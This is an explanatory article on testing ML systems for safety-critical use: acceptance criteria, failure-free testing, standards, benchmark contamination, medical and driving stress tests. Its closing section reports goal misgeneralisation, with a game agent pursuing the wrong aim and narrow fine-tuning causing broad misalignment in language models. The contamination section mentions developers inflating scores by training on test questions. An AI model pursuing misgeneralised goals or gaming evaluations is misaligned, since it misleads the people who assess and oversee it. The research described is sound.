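$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,A(i)\,\wedge\,G(i,M(i))} P(i)}{\sum_{i:\,A(i)} P(i)} \ge AC$$

Here $P(i)$ is the probability of input $i$ in actual use, and $A$ and $G$ are the assumptions and guarantees of the network's contract. The denominator adds up the probabilities of all inputs that satisfy the assumptions. The numerator includes only those for which the output also meets the guarantees. $AC$ is the acceptance criterion, a minimum probability of success. With a criterion of 98%, the pedestrian detector fails even though it found 98.1% of people in its test set, because its recall weighted by the operational profile was 95.3%.

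Inputs that violate the assumptions count in neither the numerator nor the denominator of the fraction. Developers can therefore meet the condition by excluding fog from the operational design domain, without changing the network. This is legitimate if the car stays out of fog, but showing that it does requires separate evidence.

### Why measuring the failure rate isn't enough

Burton gives two reasons why counting a network's failures on a large random sample is not enough to justify deployment. Nobody can fully characterise $P$ for open roads, so any measured failure rate depends on an unknown mix of easy and difficult inputs. Failures are also spread unevenly over the inputs, because particular triggering conditions cause them.

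Suppose 100 rare conditions each occur once in 50,000 inputs, and the network fails on every one. A random test of 10,000 inputs will show about 20 failures, so the estimated failure rate will be close to the true rate of 0.2%. But the test will include only about 18 of the conditions. If the developers fix those, about 82 will remain, and the next random test will again reveal only a fraction of them.

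A failure rate also doesn't show whether errors are isolated or consecutive. Software that combines several frames can filter out isolated misses, but not thirty in a row, because it then has no detections to combine. Lower permitted failure rates also require more precise estimates, which soon take more data than anyone can collect.

Burton therefore adds targeted tests of the individual weaknesses. Each test $k$ applies a measure $E_k$ to its own set of inputs $S_k$ and compares the result with a validation target $VT_k$. For a pedestrian detector, the measures might be recall at night, coverage of pairs of conditions, and the share of images on which fog of a certain density makes no difference. The argument then has the form

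$$\left(E_1(S_1, M) \ge VT_1\right) \wedge \dots \wedge \left(E_n(S_n, M) \ge VT_n\right) \;\Rightarrow_{\text{ind}}\; 1 - \lambda \ge AC$$

where $\lambda$ is the failure rate. The arrow stands for an inductive step. The test results make the conclusion more credible, but all of them can be true and the conclusion false. Burton calls this a "leap of faith" and wants to make it as small as possible. A fuller version of the formula also requires a minimum diagnostic coverage from the runtime checks for each class of error.

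How strongly test results support deployment depends on how well each measured property predicts the failures that matter, and developers have to argue for that connection for every test. Some tests predict these failures poorly. In Taori and colleagues' comparison, for example, extra robustness to adversarial attacks did not predict extra accuracy on newly collected images.

Engineers usually set out the whole argument in a safety case, a structured justification that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The safety case divides its main claim into smaller ones until evidence supports each one. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, review several ways to express confidence in such an argument. One counts "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim, such as "all the test images come from one city". If the engineers have ruled out three of five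 defeaters, the confidence is 3/5, but this is not a probability of 60%, and it can't be combined with a measured recall.

### How much failure-free driving is enough?

If a network fails with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent trials, the probability of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below $p$, testers need enough trials for this probability to drop to 5%:

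$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a network fails less than once in 10,000 inputs takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

The same rule applies to distances. Burton and colleagues (2026) cite an average of 3.85 million km between collisions and report that a manufacturer would need to drive about 11.6 million test kilometres, three times that distance, without a collision to demonstrate this rate. If one collision occurs, the required distance rises to about 18 million km.

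The test is also hard to pass for a car that is safer than the benchmark. A car twice as safe would have an average of 1.5 collisions in 11.6 million km, so its chance of having none and passing is only 22%. To have a 90% chance of passing, a car would have to be about 28 times as safe as the benchmark.

For comparison, the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) reports that all companies with testing permits together drove more than nine million miles (14.5 million km) in the state in a year. That is far enough for one demonstration, but the total combines driving by different companies with different software.

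Deaths are much rarer than collisions, so measuring their rate takes far more driving. By one well-known estimate, it takes 8.8 billion miles to measure a death rate like that of American drivers to within 20%. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 400 years. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one participant asks why anybody would use only a hundred cars. With 100,000 cars driving one hour a day on 250 days a year, the test would take 14 years. That is a fair objection to the 400-year figure, but a manufacturer with 100,000 cars on the road has already deployed them, so it can't use this test to decide whether to deploy.

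The software will also change during those 14 years. The rule of three assumes a constant failure probability, which requires a frozen system in an unchanging environment, as Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) describe it in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*. Strictly speaking, the count of failure-free tests must therefore restart after every retraining.

Zhao and colleagues try to reduce the amount of testing by giving credit for earlier evidence, such as formal verification and careful data collection. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, doesn't ask assessors for a complete probability distribution over possible failure rates. It might ask only for a confidence $\theta$ that the rate is no higher than some small value $\epsilon$, and then assume the least favourable distribution that fits this statement. If the required rate is $p_{\text{req}}$,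 the confidence after $n$ trials without failure is at least

$$\frac{\theta\,(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta\,(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)\,(1-p_{\text{req}})^n}$$

If the required failure rate is one in 10,000, assessors who are already 90% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000 need about 8,300 failure-free trials to reach 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement. The rule of three requires 30,000. Assessors who start with 50% confidence need about 33,000, so they save nothing. The saving comes entirely from the initial 90% confidence, which seems hard to justify for a deep network on an open road.

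### When the test data are themselves doubtful

All these calculations assume that the test data are correctly labelled and representative. In a second example, Burton and colleagues consider a network that passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, a recall of 99.5%, against a target of 98%. Sampling error is negligible, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 99.4% to 99.6%. But after adjusting for possible labelling errors and for images that may not represent the road, they estimate a recall of 98.76%, with a lower confidence bound below 98%. The network's makers therefore can't claim to have met the target.

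Adjustments of this kind use subjective logic, a calculus that divides an opinion about a claim into belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$, which add up to 1. The starting values are calculated from the counts of successes and errors, and the formula for $u$ is the same as in the CUBICS method for shadow mode. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) applies this to a cone-detection network that found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives $b = 0.9558$, $d = 0.0434$ and $u = 0.0008$. The paper then adds uncertainty by hand because so little is known about the dataset's quality.

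Herd and Burton add it by a rule. If $t$ is the degree of trust in the evidence, the opinion becomes

$$b' = t\,b, \qquad d' = t\,d, \qquad u' = 1 - t\,(b + d)$$

so distrust turns both belief and disbelief into uncertainty. They tried this on a network that recognises German traffic signs, where missing a construction sign could be dangerous. The network found 470 of the 480 construction signs in the test set, a recall of 98%.

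| What the estimate takes into account | Lower bound on recall |
|---|---|
| Number of test images | 95.6% |
| Also how well the network's confidence matches its accuracy | 94% |
| Also a dataset that covers 99% of the specified combinations | 91% |
| Also a dataset that covers only 90% of them | 70% |

Herd and Burton describe these as the lower ends of 95% intervals, but the first row matches a 99% interval. A 95% interval would start at about 96.2%. The table still shows how quickly doubts about the data come to matter more than the measurement itself.

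Burton and colleagues reached 98.76% by a different calculation, but Herd and Burton's rule makes it easier to see why the lower bound drops so far. Under that rule, a trust of 98.5% would also turn 99.5% into 98.76%. The uncertainty would then be about 1.5%, as high as after only 130 tests, and the 95% interval would start at about 96.3%. A million more tests on the same kind of data would barely change these figures. Checking the labels and image sources would help much more. If these checks raised the trust to 99.5%, the lower bound would be about 98.2% and the network would pass.

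However, nobody can measure trust the way they count missed signs. The rule also treats the doubtful part of the evidence as equally likely to be a success or a failure, which is a convention rather than a finding. Herd and Burton say that further experiments are needed to show how well their intervals capture the actual statistical uncertainty.

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives a simpler method for handling label errors. In the worst case, every wrong label hides a dangerous failure, so the method adds the share of wrong labels to the upper bound on the failure rate. In the paper's example, the developers could accept 149 missed objects if all the labels were right, but fewer than 64 if one label in 1,000 were wrong.

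The choice of method can decide whether a network passes. Suppose 1% of the labels in the 40,000 tests may be wrong. Adding this to a failure rate of at most 0.57% gives 1.57%, so the recall is at least 98.4% and the network meets the target. Subjective logic with a trust of 99% gives a lower bound on recall of about 97.2%, so the network fails. A trust of 99% doesn't mean quite the same as 1% wrong labels, but an assessor who receives only the final figure can't see the difference.

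### Adding up regions of the input space

The estimates so far treat the network as a black box. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021), by Zhao and colleagues, uses robustness tests to get more information from each labelled image. It divides the input space into $m$ small cells and adds up their contributions to the probability of an error on a random input:

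$$\text{probability of misclassification} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} Op_i\, \lambda_i$$

Here $Op_i$ is the probability that an input in actual use falls into cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the share of inputs in that cell that the network gets wrong. This resembles the weighted sum over slices such as "rain at night", but the cells are much smaller, because they must be smaller than the distance between classes for every input in a cell to have the same right answer. Testers then need only one label per cell, and can measure $\lambda_i$ by running the network on random points around the labelled one.

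The sum over cells includes both insufficient robustness and insufficient generalisation. If a network recognises a stop sign but gets 2 of 1,000 slightly altered versions wrong, it lacks some robustness, and that cell has a failure probability of 0.2%. If it classifies an unfamiliar sign and all 1,000 altered versions as a speed limit, it is perfectly robust there but has failed to generalise, and the failure probability is 100%. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, consider this combination new because earlier reliability estimates used the operational profile but not the evidence on robustness. They also argue that the share of harmful disturbances is more useful in practice than knowing whether one exists, because every application tolerates some risk. This argument is reasonable for dirt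 and noise but not for deliberate attacks.

The method's main problem is the number of cells. In the running example, each input has two numbers, and the square of possible inputs divides into 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so the same division would produce $250^{3072}$ cells. Practically all of them would contain no labelled image, so testers would have to assume their probabilities and failure rates. Dong and colleagues extended the method to make it more practical for larger inputs and tried it on simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle. But their safety argument still depends on how rigorously the developers have divided the space and estimated the operational profile.

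Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, draw the boundaries differently, by analysing the layers of a trained network mathematically and grouping images that it processes in the same way. They then use random tests to estimate the remaining error probability, with an upper confidence limit. This lets testers show that their tests have exercised the whole network. But the groups are specific to one network, so developers have to work them out again after retraining.

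### Does redundancy reduce the testing?

Peleska and colleagues want to use their estimates for freight trains that run without staff on ordinary tracks. They calculate that at speeds of up to 120 km/h, a train could detect obstacles with less than one hazard in ten million hours, even with cameras alone. The design has three subsystems with two channels each, and the train goes into a safe state unless all three subsystems agree.

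Redundancy like this can greatly reduce the test data needed. Suppose a system may miss at most one obstacle in ten million. With a single network, the rule of three requires 30 million tests without a miss. If two networks fail independently, their miss probabilities multiply, so each may miss about one obstacle in 3,160 and needs only about 9,500 tests without a miss.

The saving depends on the channels failing independently, which Peleska and colleagues assume. Zhao and colleagues warn that a hard input is likely to make both channels fail. Suppose that one obstacle in 1,000 appears in dense fog, and that each of two channels misses 30% of these and no others. Each channel then misses 0.03% of all obstacles, which is within its limit. If the failures were independent across all obstacles, both channels would miss the same obstacle about nine times in 100 million. But all the misses occur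 in fog. Even if they are independent there, both channels miss 9% of the foggy obstacles, or nine in 100,000 of all obstacles, which is a thousand times higher.

Developers can look for dependence between the two networks' failures by testing both on the same inputs. In the example, both networks would fail on an average of three inputs in about 33,000 joint tests, so strong dependence is fairly easy to find. Proving that the remaining dependence is small enough would again take 30 million joint tests. There is little reason to assume that two networks trained on the same camera images fail independently.

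### What standards and regulators ask for

The main documents on AI in safety-critical products state what kind of evidence developers should provide about generalisation and robustness, but none sets a pass mark for either. They differ in how explicitly they separate the two.

| Document | Insufficient generalisation | Insufficient robustness | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 (road vehicles) | data requirements that follow from the intended inputs; attention to distribution shift and out-of-distribution inputs | tests under the disturbances that the safety requirements list | published December 2024; marked for revision in February 2026 |
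| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (functional safety in general) | changes in data and environment as risk factors | resilience to adversarial and other malicious inputs as a risk factor | advisory report of January 2024; a specification with requirements, TS 22440, is meant to follow it |
| EASA's concept paper on machine learning, second issue (aviation) | limits on the generalisation gap, which developers then check on test data | stability under small changes to the input, and robustness in adverse conditions | guidance of March 2024; EASA put more formal provisions out for consultation in November 2025 |

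ISO/PAS 8800 leaves most of the work to developers, who have to build an assurance argument, choose the metrics and justify the targets, as in BSI's stop-sign example. A carmaker can follow the document and still choose a weak target, so an assessor has to examine the reasoning behind the target as well as the test result.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report and imposes no obligations. It sorts uses of AI technology into three groups: those that existing safety standards cover sufficiently, those where developers can compensate with additional measures, and those for which no adequate measures are known. Deep networks for perception don't fit the first group, because the existing standards assume a full written specification.

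EASA's guidance separates insufficient generalisation from insufficient robustness most clearly, but its limits on the generalisation gap are hard to meet with formal bounds. The agency's study found these bounds inconclusive for deep networks, so in practice developers have to rely on a clean test set. The guidance also doesn't explain how to derive a network's performance requirement from the safety objective for the whole aircraft.

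The choice of standard can also affect which products can be certified. Peleska and colleagues argue that driverless freight trains and metros could be certified today if assessors used ISO 21448 and UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, alongside the existing railway standards. Only obstacle detection would need the two additional standards, because conventional methods can cover the rest of the train's control system. They consider driverless high-speed passenger trains infeasible for now, because nobody has shown that obstacle detection is reliable enough above 120 km/h.

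Some regulators start from the behaviour of the whole vehicle. The UK government's *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles consultation* describes a scheme in three parts: technical approval of the vehicle type, authorisation to drive without a human, and continued monitoring in use. According to a minister's letter of June 2026, copied in Beyond The Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026), driverless cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The full framework was not yet in place at that time. Because vehicles are monitored in use, the regulator doesn't have to rely entirely on tests before approval, which makes sense given the sample sizes involved. But the benchmark is stated in words, so somebody still has to turn it into a collision rate and then into a requirement for a network.

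*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, concludes that general performance metrics are not usually sufficient for evaluating safety. It calls for metrics tied to particular tasks and operating scenarios. It also says that formal verification can only handle networks orders of magnitude smaller than those currently used for perception. This is still largely true, although the 2026 verification competition included one very large network. The report also finds little in research or standards about evaluating networks once they are part of a working system.

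### Where do the thresholds come from?

The 98% recall target in Burton and colleagues' example also needs justification. Dong and colleagues propose starting with the hazards of the whole system, setting a tolerable rate for each, and working down through a fault tree, a diagram of how failures of individual parts combine into an accident. They suggest setting the tolerable rates by comparison with human performance or with existing systems that don't use AI.

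Here is an example of such a derivation, with invented figures except for the 3.85 million km. Suppose a car is allowed to hit at most one pedestrian in that distance, and somebody steps into its path every 1,000 km, which makes 3,850 encounters. If radar and emergency braking prevent 95% of the collisions that would follow a miss by the network, the network may miss the pedestrian in about one encounter in 190, or 0.5%. If they prevent only 80%, the limit is 0.13%. A wrong assumption about another part of the car can therefore change the network's target by a factor of four.

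The derivation also assigns all of the acceptable risk to missed pedestrians, leaving none for planning errors or worn brakes. Its result applies per encounter, but developers usually measure recall per image, so 98% recall per image doesn't show whether the network meets even the looser limit.

The safety target is just as open to dispute. Zhao and colleagues mention a target of 100 times the safety of an average human driver. If the average driver had one collision every 3.85 million km, the rule of three would require 1.16 billion km without a collision. Manufacturers may be tempted to choose a target they can afford to test. An assessor can guard against this by asking for the target and its assumptions before the tests begin.

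## Do the two causes apply to large pretrained models?

Slices, safe radii and acceptance criteria suit a network with one task and a training set its developers can inspect. Large pretrained models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 have neither. Developers train them on text and images from much of the internet, and people use them for tasks as different as assessing a rash, interpreting an X-ray and planning the path of a car.

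Testing generalisation requires inputs that differ from the training data, but outsiders usually can't tell which inputs those are for a pretrained model. *Test of Time* (2025) reports that most developers of leading models don't publish their training data, even if they release the parameters. The engineers who investigated the missed pedestrian in a poncho could search their training set for ponchos, but nobody outside OpenAI can search GPT-5's.

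The ODD is just as hard to state. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that without one, the risks of general models have become intractable to evaluate because the models have so many possible uses. These models also have no operational profile, so testers don't know how much weight to give medical questions compared with tax questions.

Many questions also have several right answers. A doctor can give the same advice in different words, and a driver may avoid a cyclist by braking or by changing lanes. Testers therefore need a set $Y(x)$ of acceptable decisions and a function $d$ that extracts the decision from an output, such as "see a doctor today". The output $f(x)$ is wrong if $d(f(x)) \notin Y(x)$, and a model is robust to a harmless change from $x$ to $x'$ if $d(f(x')) = d(f(x))$.

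Extracting the decision is itself a source of error. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to judge whether free-text answers matched the reference. In *SSP*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that such judges are sensitive to an answer's length and style. Their method uses a language model only to sort the answer's content into fixed categories, and a conventional program does the scoring.

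### Checking for test questions in the training data

A pretrained model may answer a test question correctly because the question was in its training data. Researchers call this contamination. It has the same effect as leakage into a held-out test set, but it is harder to prevent because published test questions spread online. According to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), developers may collect a benchmark's files from the internet, along with blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions, and some deliberately include test questions to get a higher score.

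Developers can search their training data for the test questions, but a text search misses paraphrases and translations. People without access to the training data have to infer contamination from the model's behaviour. *LastingBench* (2025) describes PaCoST, a method that creates a similar counterpart for each question and checks whether the model is more confident on the originals. Suppose the model is 3 percentage points more confident on average over 400 pairs, and the differences have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error is $20/\sqrt{400} = 1$ point, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The model could still be less confident on the counterparts because they are harder or more awkwardly worded.

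Other methods measure the probability the model assigns to the exact words of a test question. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) reports that these probabilities can be weak signals of contamination in modern models. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models that reason step by step before answering are even harder to check, because their developers don't release the reasoning texts used in training.

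Testers can avoid much of the problem by using questions written after the model's training cutoff. A lower score on these questions than on older ones suggests contamination of the older ones, unless the new questions are harder. Testing an older model that trained on neither set helps to separate the two explanations. If the model under test scores 80% on the old questions and 70% on the new ones, while the older model scores 62% and 58%, the new questions' difficulty probably accounts for about 4 of the 10 points.

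They can also rewrite old questions and see whether the score drops, but a drop has two possible explanations. The model may have memorised the original wording, in which case the original score overstated how well it generalises. Or it may be sensitive to wording in general, which is insufficient robustness. Rewriting both old and new questions helps to decide between them, as in this invented example:

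| | Original wording | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from before the end of training | 85% | 76% |
| Questions from after it | 74% | 73% |

Memorisation is the better explanation, because paraphrasing hardly affects the new questions. If the scores in both rows had fallen by 9 points, sensitivity to wording would be more likely. Memorisation may also have raised the 76%. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites experiments in which training on altered copies of test questions raised scores almost as much as training on clean data from the same field.

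A more drastic rewrite changes the correct answer. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* took 100 medical exam questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which a clinician confirmed was now correct for 68 of them. Accuracy fell substantially, according to *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A model that had memorised the old answer would fail this test, but so might one that had rarely seen the new option in training, or one that could identify the right diagnosis but couldn't rule out all the others.

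### Paraphrases, reordered options and repeated runs

Robustness tests for images limit the size of the disturbance. This works badly for text, because inserting "not" can reverse a question's meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. Testers instead choose changes that shouldn't affect the answer, such as paraphrasing the question, reordering the options or adding irrelevant text.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) measures the share of three paraphrases of a question on which a model keeps its answer. In its worked example, a question about a newborn with a heart defect, GPT-4o-mini changed its answer on one of the three paraphrases, a stability of 67%. The printed extract of that paraphrase has "distinct facial features" where the original question mentions a small jaw and a cleft palate. If the full paraphrase also left out these details, it gave the model less clinical evidence,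 and the changed answer doesn't show a lack of robustness.

Paraphrasing can also inflate a score. Some tests calculate the probability a model assigns to each option and count the most probable one as its answer. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) found that trying several wordings of the correct option, but only one of each wrong option, raised scores by 5 to 9 points, because the correct option had more chances to be the most probable.

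For reordered options, *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) uses the flip rate, the share of questions on which the model changes its answer. Flip rates need a baseline, because many models choose their words partly at random and may give different answers to an identical question. If a model gives answer $a$ with probability $p_a$, two runs disagree with probability

$$1 - \sum_a p_a^2$$

If a model answers "A" 80% of the time and "B" 20% of the time, two runs on the same question will give different answers 32% of the time. A flip rate of 35% after reordering the options would therefore be little evidence that their order affects the answer. Testers can switch off the randomness, but then they measure only one of the answers that users might get.

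Repeated runs are informative only if testers compare answers to the same question. *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* ran each question ten times and gave a standard deviation of 0.34 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was right 87% of the time. The study interpreted this low figure as a sign of consistency. But any set of answers that is 87% right has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.87 \times 0.13} = 0.34$, however the errors are distributed over the questions.

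Accuracy alone can also miss instability. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), four systems that answer questions about tissue images changed their answers on 8% to 23% of questions after paraphrasing. This had no detectable effect on their accuracy because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones. Stable answers can still be wrong, and *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) warns that a clinician may take a repeated wrong diagnosis as a sign of confidence.

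### Stress tests of medical models

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested six models on questions from medical journals. For 175 of these, clinicians had agreed that nobody could answer without the image. Each question had five options, so guessing would give 20%. These are the results for GPT-5:

| Change to the options | Accuracy with the image | Accuracy without the image |
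|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| New order | 70.9% | 32.0% |
| All four wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones | 90.9% | 20.0% |

Without the image, GPT-5 did much better than chance until Gu and colleagues removed the original wrong options. Those options must have helped it, either because the questions were in its training data or because exam writers choose wrong options that resemble the right one. The effect of reordering is less certain, because the changes amount to 8 and 10 questions out of 175, and accuracy with the image went up.

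On 40 other questions, Gu and colleagues swapped the image for one that matched a wrong option, which made that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they interpret as brittle reliance on learned pairings of images and answers. But a model that ignored the image would have kept its old answers and got nearly all the new questions wrong, so GPT-5 evidently used many of the images. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder to interpret.

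In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 chest X-rays with accompanying text and asked whether each X-ray was normal or abnormal. Half were normal. In some tests, they replaced the text or the image with that of a patient who had the opposite diagnosis.

| Input | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Matching image and text | 83% | 83% |
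| Original image, opposite text | 18% | 17% |
| Original text, opposite image | 82% | 82% |
| Text only | 83% | 83% |
| Image only | 67% | 68% |

These models mostly followed the text, which the scoring counts as right in the third row and wrong in the second. The third row alone could therefore make them look robust to changes in the image. The test also allows only "normal" or "abnormal" as an answer, whereas a careful radiologist would report that the text and the image don't match.

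Both models did well on the tests that most resemble robustness tests. With up to five irrelevant reports added, such as one on a knee X-ray, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 86% to 84%, while that of LLaVA 1.5, an older open model, fell from 79% to 66%. The newer models' main weakness is closer to reliance on a spurious cue, and therefore to insufficient generalisation. But good results with irrelevant text may not carry over to other tasks. *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (2026) tested how models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored psychiatric patients' risk of hospitalisation, and found that the first five irrelevant variables caused the largest rise in instability.

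Gourabathina and colleagues compared models' and doctors' judgements of whether a patient could stay at home, needed a visit or needed a test. They also rewrote the patients' descriptions to change the gender or the tone. GPT-4o agreed with the doctors' majority judgement on 91.7% of the original cases, slightly more than individual doctors did (90.5%), but its agreement fell by 10.1 percentage points when the descriptions used more colourful language.

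A more emotional description may suggest a more serious illness, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the doctors' majority recommendation had stayed the same. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0, while the doctors gained 0.8. The way the cases were selected largely explains the doctors' stability, but not the models' losses. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

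### Driving with a single network

Most of the tests for cars assume that a separate network detects pedestrians and signs. But in an end-to-end system, a single network turns camera images into steering commands or a planned path. Vision-language-action models also output a text explanation of their actions. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) notes that separate modules make errors easier to trace but often generalise poorly to diverse scenarios, partly because a detector that outputs only boxes and labels discards the context.

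If a system has no separate perception output, engineers can't measure how many pedestrians it detects. Feng and colleagues point out that engineers can't tell from a collision rate whether the system missed an object, misjudged the risk or chose an unsuitable action. A model can output a correct description of a hazard and a statement that it will slow down, yet plan a path on which the vehicle accelerates.

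Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, studied this problem in Alpamayo-1.5, Nvidia's vision-language-action model. They built 144 simulated scenes with a stationary obstacle in the car's lane, and matching scenes without it. In 58.1% of its planned paths, the car drove into the obstacle. They considered three explanations:

- **The network holds no information about the obstacle.** This was not the case, because a simple classifier could tell from the network's internal values whether an obstacle was present, almost without error.
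- **The network can't generate a safe path.** This wasn't the main problem either. When the researchers steered the path generation away from the obstacle's exact position, without retraining, the share of collisions fell to 14.5%.
- **The information has too little influence on the path.** The evidence supports this explanation. On recorded drives, deleting the car's recent motion changed its planned progress along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras.

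The classifier shows only that the information is present, and the network may not be able to use it in that form. Still, a perception test would have misled the developers about where the fault was. An ordinary test on recorded drives would have misled them too, since only 2.5% of the planned paths in that test touched a stationary object. Human drivers rarely brake so late, so such recordings contain few emergencies. The lack of emergencies in training data would also explain the weakness as insufficient generalisation in planning rather than perception.

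Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, reached a similar conclusion about DiffusionDrive, an end-to-end system that still outputs the objects it detects. It detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its simulated collisions, although their definition is generous. A vehicle counts as detected if the system finds it at least half the time it is between 5 and 35 metres away. The retraining result is stronger evidence. Retraining only the planning part with 50 generated emergencies, while leaving perception unchanged, reduced the collision rate from 37.5% to 19.2%.

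Asking a vision-language model about the scene may not reliably test the perception it uses to plan a path. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found that Alpamayo-1.5's written reasoning had no measurable influence on its path. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) cites the same benchmark as showing that accuracy on questions about causes was uncorrelated with accuracy of the planned path.

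Robustness scores on questions about images can also mislead. Mammen and colleagues tested five models on images with added glare, fog, motion blur and lens obstructions. Fog lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B only from 55.8% to 55.3% on questions from French driving theory tests, while glare lowered it from 42.1% to 29.5% on questions about objects in street scenes. The small drop on the theory questions may mean that the model's answers hardly depended on the pictures. *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) removes the image altogether, which is a useful control. If performance doesn't change without the image, stable performance in fog isn't evidence of robustness.

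Formal verification can still work for small end-to-end networks if engineers redefine a wrong output. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, calculated how large a steering error would take a simulated car out of its lane at 20 miles per hour. The limit was 1.2% of full steering, or about 0.84 degrees. They then blended a clear image with a foggy, dark or low-sun image from the same camera position:

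$$x(s) = x_{\text{clear}} + s\,(x_{\text{cond}} - x_{\text{clear}}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

A verifier bounded the steering error for every strength $s$ at once. One network's error was largest at an intermediate strength, so checking only the two end images would have passed it. The largest network had about 102,000 neurons and controlled only the steering, so the result is far from a proof for a complete driving system.

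Companies disagree on whether to give up separate perception outputs. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of end-to-end systems. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company trains its components together but still passes explicit objects and road elements between them, so that other software can check the result. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that a separate validation layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Axios notes that stricter safety standards would also favour Waymo commercially. But the explicit outputs do help with diagnosis, and they are probably why Waymo could report that its car had detected the flood water before driving into it.

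### Goal misgeneralisation

Some systems stay competent in new situations but pursue the wrong aim. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated this with agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. In the game CoinRun, an agent must get past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still avoided the obstacles but ran to the far right and ignored the coin.

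An agent that aims for the coin earns the same reward as one that aims for the right-hand end, as long as the coin is at the end. A held-out test on new levels of the same kind would give the agent a perfect score whichever aim it had learned. Even with the coin in random places, a success rate could be misleading, because the agent may touch the coin by accident on its way to the right. Testers have to design levels where the two aims lead to different places and look at where the agent goes.

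The usual remedies can make some errors worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions. With better predictions, the agent makes fewer clumsy mistakes, but if it misjudges which results are desirable, it will reach the wrong ones more efficiently.

It is less clear how far the idea extends beyond games. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) says that the examples available then conclusively showed only behaviour that looks like pursuit of a wrong goal, and that a wrong goal can be hard to distinguish from incompetence in practice. For example, a network that has learned to recognise tumours by the ruler beside them could be described as finding rulers well or as diagnosing tumours badly. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a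 related effect in language models, where further training on a narrow topic, such as harmful advice, can make a model behave badly on unrelated topics.

### Are the two names still adequate?

Many engineers still use the terms "generalisation" and "robustness" to decide what to test. According to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 requires artificial edge cases that help validate the limits of a model's generalisation and robustness. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) treats its subject as a strict subset of generalisation failures, so the existing term still covers it. The tests also transfer reasonably well to large pretrained models, with new questions replacing data from new hospitals in generalisation tests and paraphrases replacing noise in robustness tests.

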